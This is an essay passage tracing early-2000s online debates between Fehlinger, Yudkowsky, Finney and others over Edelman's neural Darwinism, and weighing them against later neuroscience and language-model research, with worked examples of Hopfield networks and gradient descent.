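In *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, Yudkowsky named the top layer of his stack deliberation and renamed the Physicist's Paradigm "physics envy". He now described intelligence as a supersystem of specialised parts that depend on one another. He pointed out that the heart supplies the whole body with oxygen and isn't a special organ for running down prey, so an animal without one stops working altogether instead of just hunting more slowly.

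He argued from genetics that the complicated parts of a mind must be nearly universal in a species. Suppose an eye needed five independent genes, for the retina, lens, cornea, iris and optic nerve, and that one individual in five carried each gene. The chance of being born with a complete eye would be

(1/5)^5 = 1/3125

Yudkowsky argued that selection could hardly favour an eye that very few individuals had, so each new part can spread only when the parts it relies on are already common. He concluded that AI researchers should study the machinery that all humans share, not the small differences between people.

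Yudkowsky was discussing variation between the genes of individuals, whereas Edelman emphasized variation between groups of neurons inside one brain. Yudkowsky's point therefore does not conflict with Edelman's, though it sounds like a rebuke. An adaptation that everyone shares can still produce variety within each person, as the immune system does.

The paper has a better answer to Edelman's claim that bodies and action must come before logic. Evolution has no foresight, so it had to produce complex animals first and reached general intelligence late, by chance. Designers can plan all the parts together and begin with a mind that is primitive but complete. Yudkowsky suggested that human thought may rely on the senses partly because the neural tissue was already there for evolution to reuse. He did not think it was absurd for the first AI researchers to try to manage without senses, but he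 thought they were wrong to assume that the senses were irrelevant. They should have found out what the senses contribute to thinking and then supplied a substitute. He therefore agreed with Fehlinger that an AI needs what the senses provide, but not that it must get this the way animals do. Only a working AI could show whether a substitute would work.

### A triangular lightbulb

Fehlinger had an ally in Damien Broderick, an Australian science-fiction writer and critic. Broderick had thanked him for the June 2000 essay, calling it a "fine (and somewhat critical) summary" in a message that Fehlinger quoted three days after posting the essay. On 12 April 2001 Broderick wrote that Fehlinger's new post helped clarify a central problem he had felt with Yudkowsky's outlines. His one reservation was that the influence of a whole lifetime on the present moment is probably very faint. In his doctoral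 dissertation, about twelve years earlier, he had judged Hopfield networks the most plausible model of the mind then available.

A Hopfield network is a set of units, each either on (+1) or off (−1), with a connection of some strength between every pair. Its "energy" is

E = −Σ w_ij × s_i × s_j

where s_i and s_j are the states of two units, w_ij is the strength of the connection between them, and the sum counts each pair once. Units switch only when that lowers the energy, so the network slides downhill until it reaches a valley. To store a pattern, one sets the connections so that the pattern lies at the bottom of a valley.

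A network of three units can store the pattern (+1, +1, −1) if the connection between the first two units is set to +1 and the other two connections are set to −1. If the network starts from a damaged copy, (+1, −1, −1), its energy is +1. Switching the second unit to +1 lowers the energy to −3 and restores the pattern, so the network recalls the whole memory from part of it without looking anything up in a list.

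Yudkowsky said he couldn't tell from Broderick's post what the problem was, and asked whether it concerned memory for past events or the role of experience in forming concepts. Broderick answered that he could only be more general, and sent a link to some lecture notes on such networks. Yudkowsky, who already knew about the networks, thought they were fine for problems with a single layer but couldn't do something like visualise a triangular lightbulb. A network that settles into the nearest stored memory is good at recovering a lightbulb or a triangle, but imagining a triangular lightbulb means giving the lightbulb a triangle's shape while keeping everything else about it.

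Anders Sandberg, who modelled memory with neural networks in Stockholm, joined the discussion on 14 April. He agreed that a single Hopfield network was "rather boring" but said that such networks became interesting when researchers connected several of them. He was working on memory models in which two or more networks learn from each other, and he and his colleagues had devised ways for networks to represent combinations of features. A network that could imagine the lightbulb didn't seem impossible to him, though he conceded that binding, or keeping track of which features belong together, was a complex problem.

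Sandberg supported Edelman's side better here than Broderick, who listed sympathetic theorists but never said what was wrong with CaTAI. Edelman's reentrant maps are also linked networks, and his simulation with nine visual areas had kept the features of two objects separate. However, the simulation only had to sort out objects it was shown, and composing an object that nobody has seen is harder.

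### Foals and paralysed bodies

Hal Finney, a programmer known for his work on encryption software, challenged Fehlinger's account of communication. In a reply of 12 April, he granted that people sometimes imagine each other's minds in intimate conversation. But he argued that a greeting has no deep meaning to look for, and that someone asking a series of factual questions needs only enough shared experience to clear up ambiguities.

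Finney then turned to Freeman's claim that a brain brings a lifetime's experience to every moment. He argued that if this is true of humans, it should also be true of other animals, since their brains aren't so different. Yet foals can run with the herd within hours of birth, when they have almost no experience. Finney concluded that a brain mostly brings billions of years of evolution to each moment, and that messages succeed because evolution has structured our brains to draw meaning from them.

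Fehlinger answered on 14 April that a horse was a poor example and that Finney should have picked an invertebrate. This objection was weak, because the foal is awkward for Freeman precisely because it is a mammal with a brain much like ours. Fehlinger's main answer came from *Darwin Machines and the Nature of Knowledge*, a 1993 book by the psychobiologist Henry Plotkin. An animal's genes are fixed at conception, so genes can keep up with slow changes over many generations but not with changes inside one lifetime. Some species cope by living briefly and having many varied offspring. Others have evolved devices that let an individual track fast changes. Plotkin names the immune system and the brain's mechanisms of intelligence as two such devices. He calls ordinary evolution the primary heuristic and these devices the secondary heuristic.

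Fehlinger refused to set evolved structure against experience, writing, "Certainly not 'versus'!" He argued that the secondary heuristic couldn't exist without the primary one, and said he knew of no measure of which mattered more. He proposed counting the evolutionary history of the human race as experience in a broader sense.

With that he conceded most of what Finney had said about foals and weakened his own case against designers. If a mind needs some structure that it doesn't have to learn, a programmer might supply it, as Yudkowsky hoped to do with a codic cortex.

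Fehlinger had cited Plotkin once before, in a post of 18 November 2000, to answer the neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski, who had called Darwinism a limited metaphor for the brain. Sejnowski argued that a Darwinian process has to make many copies of whatever succeeds and then mutate them, and that nothing in the brain corresponds to this. Plotkin argued that memories are copies, because the brain reconstitutes an earlier pattern of activity each time it remembers. But he admitted that nobody knew how the brain does this, and recalling one memory repeatedly is not the same as producing a population of variants. Fehlinger noted that not everyone found the wider Darwinian programme respectable.

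Fehlinger agreed that evolution prepares children to speak, but said that nobody is born knowing English. He pointed to Genie, a Californian girl whose father kept her in near-total isolation until she was thirteen. She later learned many words but never normal grammar. Her case suggests that children also need experience of language at the right age, although her years of abuse make it hard to tell how much of the damage came from the lack of language alone.

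Finney had expected little trouble in talking to AIs, since people would design them to function in human society. He thought communication needed only a common language and a common understanding of the world. Fehlinger replied with the philosopher W. V. O. Quine's *Word and Object*, in which a linguist compiles a translation manual for an unknown jungle language. Quine argued that two manuals could fit everything the speakers say, and everything they are disposed to say, and still give incompatible translations of countless sentences. In his view, remarks about things in plain view cause little trouble, but a sentence like "Neutrinos lack mass" has no meaning independent of its language for a translator to preserve.

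Fehlinger thought that similar bodies and life histories gave people good reason to believe they really were communicating. Quine offers little support for this, since his jungle speakers are human and translations of their speech are still uncertain. In the passage Fehlinger quoted, Quine even doubts that it makes sense to ask how much of a translator's success is due to a real kinship of outlook.

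Finney's last example was the most troublesome for Fehlinger. Some people trapped in paralysed bodies have developed full language skills, so Finney concluded that a machine need not "smell and taste and dance" to understand the world and could learn enough by being told. Fehlinger answered, "By being told? No", and added that being embodied is "probably necessary for intelligence", but he did not explain how the paralysed people had learned. He could have replied that most of them see, hear and feel, so they learn from much more than what they are told. That would have answered the claim about being told, but not the difficulty for Edelman, who made movement part of perception from the start. Fehlinger also did not address the greetings and factual questions, which suggest that some communication needs very little shared experience.

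### Hardware that stops changing

Another discussion began in May 2001 with evolved computer chips. Adrian Thompson, at the University of Sussex, had used artificial evolution on chips whose circuits a computer can rearrange. The results were compact and very hard to analyse, and a friend of Fehlinger's called one a "machine that we understand as badly as we understand ourselves".

Eugene Leitl liked this approach and wrote on 4 May that he wouldn't be surprised to find "a little Edelman neural darwinism" at work in a chess grandmaster's brain. Damien Sullivan thought Leitl was turning to blind selection too early. He replied the same day that the brain has specialised parts, including one for recognising faces. He also cited Steven Pinker's *Words and Rules*, which studies the mistakes people make with irregular verbs. *Words and Rules* had convinced him that people have an unconscious syntax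 with variables, which the neural networks of the time did not capture well. This was the most direct defence of symbols in the brain in these exchanges. On Sullivan's view, rules are part of how the brain works and not only a description added afterwards, though this doesn't refute Edelman, who held that rules come late.

Fehlinger joined the discussion of the chips on 6 May. He thought Edelman would snort at the comparison with brains, because selection in a brain continues for life, while a chip stops evolving once it has solved its problem. Engineers then plug it in as another piece of fixed hardware. The same goes for a neural network that a company trains on examples and sells in a product.

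James Rogers called the plasticity of hardware "utterly irrelevant". He wrote that the interaction and complexity of the data mattered, so AI should run on any reasonable piece of silicon. He asked for one thing that evolvable hardware could do and software couldn't. In return, Fehlinger asked him to name one of the trillions of living brains that anyone had replicated in software. Rogers thought this conceded the argument, since people had also taken a while to learn powered flight. Fehlinger said that some neuroscientists considered continual change the key to intelligence in all animals, and he denied that anyone could yet compare a processor with a brain without begging a lot of questions.

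Rogers was right about the principle, since Darwin III had learned on an ordinary supercomputer. Fehlinger's complaint makes more sense without the argument about hardware. A system that stops learning when it goes on sale differs from an animal, whatever it runs on. Leitl had a fair reply even to that: Edelman shouldn't dismiss a whole line of machines because of one early stage in its development.

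### Neural Darwinism on SL4

Members of SL4 discussed neural Darwinism in January 2005. A message of 31 January from the AI researcher Ben Goertzel mentions neither Fehlinger nor CaTAI, but the objection it answers bears on both. Goertzel's correspondent believed that an active symbol at the front of the cortex also activates a chain of areas back to the sensory cortex, much as "green hotdog" produces a mental image in Yudkowsky's example. If several plans competed in one part of the brain, as neural Darwinism requires, each would need its own set of active concepts all the way back, or the plans would collide. On this view, the brain would have to store every concept hundreds of times.

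Goertzel replied that neural Darwinism contradicted his correspondent's own speculative theory, not known facts about the brain. Experiments had shown that visualising something activates the primary visual cortex, but he saw no reason to infer that abstract mathematical thinking does too. If he was right, many competing thoughts would never need the sensory areas, and the copies would be unnecessary. The hotdog would then be a poor model for abstract thought, as would any account, including Fehlinger's, in which understanding always means reviving a past experience.

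## Where the two sides parted, and what later evidence shows

### Edelman's critics

In 2005 Goertzel answered a correspondent who doubted that a brain had room for enough rival plans to compete. Neuroscientists had long doubted, more broadly, whether anything in the brain should be compared to Darwinian evolution at all. Fehlinger's case depends on the answer, because if selection is only another name for ordinary learning, Edelman's theory gives no reason to think that brains and programmed machines differ in kind.

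Francis Crick, who helped discover the structure of DNA, was the most prominent critic. In about 1989, according to The Scientist's *University Briefs*, he told an audience in San Diego that Edelman's book *Neural Darwinism* contained "a number of sensible remarks and good ideas", but that nobody should infer from this that the whole book was good. According to Edelman's summary, Crick thought there was little evidence for neuronal groups, saw no need for them in explaining global mappings, and found no worthwhile comparison between natural selection and a developing brain. Fehlinger also quotes a later warning from Crick about reentry. Crick found it hard to think of a pathway in the brain that is not reentrant, and a property that nearly every pathway has cannot explain why only some of them contribute to awareness.

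Edelman replied that such criticism rested on a misunderstanding of selection. To support his claim about groups, he added two arguments to the evidence from touch maps and synchronised firing: cortical neurons are so densely interconnected that one could hardly act alone, and a group can go on working when some of its cells die. He also cited an experiment in which neurons in the two halves of a brain fired in step until researchers cut the fibres between them. That is good evidence that two-way connections coordinate distant groups, whether or not the theory should be called Darwinian.

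The idea that neurons work in groups of some kind is now standard in neuroscience. Hansel and Yuste (2024), in *Neural ensembles*, describe ensembles, or sets of neurons that fire together, as the operational units of perception, movement and memory. But they identify an ensemble by its joint activity during a task, while Edelman identified a group by its dense local wiring. They also propose that ensembles may first form because some neurons become easier to excite, rather than because synapses grow stronger, which Edelman's account of experience requires.

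The philosopher Daniel Dennett criticized Edelman on different grounds. In *Review of Varela et al. & Edelman* (1992), he wrote that Darwinian theories of learning in the brain had been around for years and that some rival models could already do more than Edelman's. He thought Edelman was wrong to believe that simulations using pseudo-random numbers were not algorithms, and that he was practising "strong AI" in spite of himself. Fehlinger quotes the journalist John Horgan's blunter paraphrase of Dennett's view, that Edelman's model was a neural network and reentry was feedback.

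Dennett was right that Darwin III is a network in the ordinary sense, since it consists of simulated cells that learn by changing the strengths of their connections. Edelman argued in its defence that a circuit inside the simulated creature registers success, with no outside observer supplying a measure of error. This did distinguish Darwin III from many networks of the time, although a designer still had to wire that circuit.

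In a July 2005 interview for Web of Stories, Edelman explained the difference between reentry and feedback by imagining a string quartet of four stubborn players, each keeping their own time. When fine threads tie their bodies together, every movement tugs on the others, and the players gradually synchronize. Edelman had a point, since the quartet, unlike a system governed by feedback, has no correct tempo to return to. But Hopfield networks also settle by mutual adjustment, and nobody denies that they are neural networks. In the same interview, Edelman admitted that his brain theory still lacked the "sense of an ending" that his work on antibodies had given him.

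### Where gradient descent fits

Edelman contrasted selection with instruction. Engineers train today's neural networks by gradient descent, which doesn't fit comfortably under either heading. The network starts with random connection strengths, called weights. It receives an example and produces an output, and a formula measures the error. Calculus then shows how a small change in each weight would affect that error, and the training program moves every weight a little in the direction that reduces it:

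new weight = old weight − η × slope

where the slope is the rate at which the error rises as that weight increases, and η sets the size of the step.

Suppose a network has a single weight, which it multiplies by its input. The weight is 1, the input is 2 and the right answer is 6, so the output of 2 is too low. If the error is half the square of the difference, its slope with respect to the weight is (2 − 6) × 2 = −8. With a learning rate η of 0.1, the weight rises to 1.8 and the output to 3.6. The next step raises the output to 4.56, and further steps bring it closer to 6. Backpropagation calculates these slopes through many layers.

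Nobody specifies that the weight should be 3, so this isn't a hand-written rule. The program corrects a single network, giving each weight its own correction, rather than trying out variants and keeping the best one. Darwin III, by contrast, depended on chance movements for its variety, and its value signal was the same for every recently active synapse.

Hamidi and Deacon (2025), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, report a usage in which instruction means following a gradient towards a known objective, while selection starts from candidates that existed before the problem did. Current networks are instructional in that sense. But Edelman objected to designers specifying categories, and gradient descent can find categories that no designer thought of. Part of the old dispute is therefore about whether "instruction" means following a gradient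 towards a known objective or relying on categories specified by a designer.

The mathematics of the two processes is closer than Edelman's contrast suggests. Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, writes both in one general form. In the simplest case of selection,

change in the average trait = slope × variance

where the slope measures how strongly success depends on the trait. Take three equally common types with trait values of 1, 2 and 3 and relative success of 0.5, 1 and 1.5. The slope is 0.5 and the variance is 2/3, so the average rises by 1/3. If all three had a trait value of 2, the variance would be zero and selection could change nothing. In gradient descent the step size takes the place of the variance, so one network can improve without any population.

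Frank presents this as a mathematical structure, not an empirical hypothesis, so we can't use it to determine which process a brain uses. It does show that the two sides disagree about whether improvement draws on variety that already exists.

Some researchers find such variety inside artificial networks too. *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* (2025) and *Evolutionary Developmental Biology Can Serve as the Conceptual Foundation* (2025) both suggest that a very large network starts with many random weights and that training selects from them. Neither claims that engineers intended this. The comparison is fair if most of the useful parts are present at the start, but less fair the more gradient descent reshapes them.

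### Variety and correction in real brains

Neural Darwinism has had a mixed reception among biologists. Hamidi and Deacon say its adoption "has been limited". *Breeding novel solutions in the brain* accepts that experiments have confirmed selection among neurons and their connections during development. But it calls the theory's name a misnomer, because evolution repeatedly generates and selects variants, while Edelman's account of development has only one round, even if that round takes years. Real brains turn out to add and lose neurons repeatedly as they develop.

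A successor theory, Darwinian neurodynamics, is meant to supply the missing rounds of reproduction by treating patterns of activity, rather than cells, as the units that reproduce. Hamidi and Deacon describe a 2021 model in which many small networks each produce a pattern representing a possible solution to a problem, and the better patterns spread to neighbouring networks. This meets Sejnowski's old demand for copies, but only in a simulation.

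Edelman's idea of degeneracy has done better. *Morphological details contribute to neuronal response variability within the same cell type* calls it a key principle for explaining how nervous systems work reliably with variable parts.

There is also new evidence that some patterns of brain activity exist before the experience they later serve. UC Santa Cruz (2025) describes experiments on organoids, tiny models of human brain tissue, which fired in structured patterns without ever receiving sensory input. The study, by Tjitse van der Molen and others, concluded that an architecture laid down in development constrains these firing sequences. *Generative emergence of non-local representations in the hippocampus* reports that when animals had to take an unfamiliar detour, the firing sequences in their hippocampus, a region important for memory and navigation, matched sequences already present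 during earlier sleep.

Edelman could interpret these sequences as a primary repertoire from which experience selects. Finney or Yudkowsky could just as easily interpret them as structure that evolution built in, and UC Santa Cruz describes a brain "preconfigured with instructions". To support Edelman's view over theirs, researchers would have to show that many different sequences compete, not just that sequences appear early.

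The most awkward result for Edelman concerns error signals. Many neuroscientists doubted that living tissue could send each neuron its own correction, and *Dynamic Network Plasticity and Sample Efficiency in Biological Neural Cultures* repeats the argument that backpropagation is probably too inefficient for biology. In *Vectorized instructive signals in cortical dendrites during a brain-computer interface task*, Francioni, Tang and colleagues (2025) looked for such corrections in six mice. In each mouse they chose two sets of four or five neurons and linked them to a striped pattern on a screen. Activity in one set turned the stripes towards a target angle that earned a reward, and activity in the other turned them away. Because the experimenters had set this rule, they knew which neurons should become more active and which less.

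They then compared the signal in each neuron's outer branches, the dendrites, with that near its cell body. While the error was shrinking, the dendritic signal was relatively strong in the helpful neurons and weak in the unhelpful ones. When the error was growing, the pattern reversed. All six mice showed this. A single signal broadcast to every neuron would have affected both groups alike. When the experimenters activated inhibitory cells that quieten the dendrites, the difference disappeared and the mice learned less well.

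The signals were faint, and a decoder that used the strength of the dendritic signals relative to those near the cell bodies predicted whether a trial would succeed only 57 per cent of the time. Francioni and colleagues also leave open where the signals come from, and how far they drive learning at the synapses rather than take part in the computation under way. The signals followed changes in the error rather than its size, which slightly favours Edelman, because the value signal in his patent follows changes in a score in much the same way. But his value signal was one number for the whole system, which may be too simple even as a model of the brain's reward chemistry. Hamidi and Deacon cite evidence that individual dopamine neurons respond to errors about different features.

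To decide between the two accounts, researchers could follow one skill from before an animal begins to learn it. They would look for several rival versions of the eventual circuit, then remove either the rivals or the tailored corrections and see whether learning fails. If both matter, as now seems quite likely, selection is part of how brains learn but no longer separates them from trained machines.

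### Learning from words

Fehlinger doubted that a collection of utterances would still encode facts about the world without the people who had made them. Finney, citing paralysed people who had mastered language, thought a machine could learn enough by being told. Neither could point to a machine that had learned from a library's worth of text. Large language models come close, since most of their training is predicting the next piece of a text, over far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. The best of them can now write working software, prove new theorems and explain everyday facts, such as why a wet floor is slippery.

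Fehlinger was too pessimistic on this point, since a learner can evidently extract a great deal about the world from written language without having lived in it. His argument against a mind made of sentences holds up better, because a language model takes in and produces strings of symbols but stores what it knows in its weights, not as a list of such strings. Fehlinger had conflated what a mind learns from with what it is made of.

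Fehlinger could still reply that models learn from text written by people with bodies, who had already burned their fingers and dropped things. That may well explain why the training works, but it concedes most of Finney's point, since being told is then enough as long as the tellers have bodies. Many current models also learn from images and sound, and practise by acting on software, so their abilities don't show what they could have learned from words alone.

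Safron, Klimaj and Sheikhbahaee defend a position close to Edelman's in their 2026 symposium paper, *Integrated World Modeling Theory (IWMT) and the Human Consciousness Hypothesis (HCH)*. They argue that language models are unlikely to form the world models behind robust general intelligence without a rich enough body, physical or virtual. A world model, in their sense, is an internal representation of oneself and one's surroundings that can be used to predict an action's results before taking it. An animal can act, sense the result and correct its model in time for the next action, which someone who only reads about actions cannot do.

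Safron and colleagues offer a theory rather than an experiment, and they acknowledge a fierce debate over whether language models already have the relevant kind of world model. Their wording also makes the claim hard to refute, because however well a model performs, a defender can say that its intelligence isn't robust or that its training gave it more embodiment than anyone had noticed.

Their allowance for virtual bodies matters because it may cover a model that writes a program, runs it, reads the error message and tries again. Such a model acts and senses the result in a world made of code. Edelman could hardly object that this world is artificial, because Darwin III also operated in an artificial one. If this counts as embodiment, the requirement no longer rules out the kind of AI that Yudkowsky had in mind, one suited to working with programs. The model might even have a simple value,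 that passing a test is better than failing it, though Fehlinger's worry about who judges good design would remain.

A fair experiment would train two models of the same design on the same text, but also give one a real or simulated body and the other enough additional text to match the extra training time. It would then test both on physical problems that no text describes. If the text-only model catches up as its training text grows, Finney was right. A gap that remains however much text is added would favour Fehlinger.

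### Improvement without readable code

Fehlinger suspected that the seed AI's need for inspectable source code tied Yudkowsky to classical AI. Yudkowsky's other writing counts against that suspicion. In September 1998, he had already defined classical AI from the outside, as the idea that symbols are the basic units of computation (*Classical AI vs. connectionism*, Yudkowsky 1998). In "Logical or Connectionist AI?", a post that MinibearRex (2012) dates to 17 November 2008, he said he believed that classical symbolic systems would never amount to a general intelligence, even on a computer as big as the moon.

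He denied that their record of failure proved this, and pointed out that neural networks had also gone about thirty years without producing general intelligence. He saw neural networks and logical systems as only two designs among a great many. He even suggested that a neural network was easier to analyse than a logical system, because more of the thinking happens inside the computer and less in the people who type in the symbols.

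That last remark is now out of date in one respect. A modern language model has source code, but the code mostly describes how the layers connect and how training proceeds. What the model has learned is stored in billions of weights. Anyone with the file can print every weight and still be unable to say why the model gave a particular answer, a problem that Darwin III also presented on a much smaller scale.

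Such models nevertheless help with AI research by writing and debugging the programs that train other models and by helping to run the experiments. A model can propose a change to the training method, try it on a small network, and keep it if the scores improve. The next large model then learns its own weights by gradient descent. Only the training program has to be readable, and no model has to understand its own weights first.

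These models also had no purpose-built codic cortex and learned programming largely from examples, as they learned English. Yudkowsky could reply that training produced something like a codic cortex inside them. His own design, in which code was only the lowest of five levels, had always left room for skills that nobody could read in the source. But he had expected programmers to build a codic cortex before anything else could start.

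The answer to Fehlinger's question about a brain with no "neural source code" is similar. In the McGovern Institute's *Neurons receive precisely tailored teaching signals as we learn*, Francioni says that he could record a person's brain while they learned the piano and still not know how to alter its activity to make them play better, because nobody knows how single neurons contribute to the performance. A researcher with a complete record of their own brain, as Yudkowsky imagined, would have the same trouble. An artificial network has one advantage, which is that calculus gives the effect of a small change in any weight on any score that can be written as a smooth formula. Gradient descent uses this to improve a network that nobody understands.

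Yudkowsky could fairly say that none of this is yet a seed AI. Retraining is slow and costly, and an AI that understood its weights might edit them directly and foresee the side effects. Researchers could test this by giving two copies of a model the same computing budget, letting one study and edit its weights while the other retrains a successor, and asking both to predict the results beforehand.
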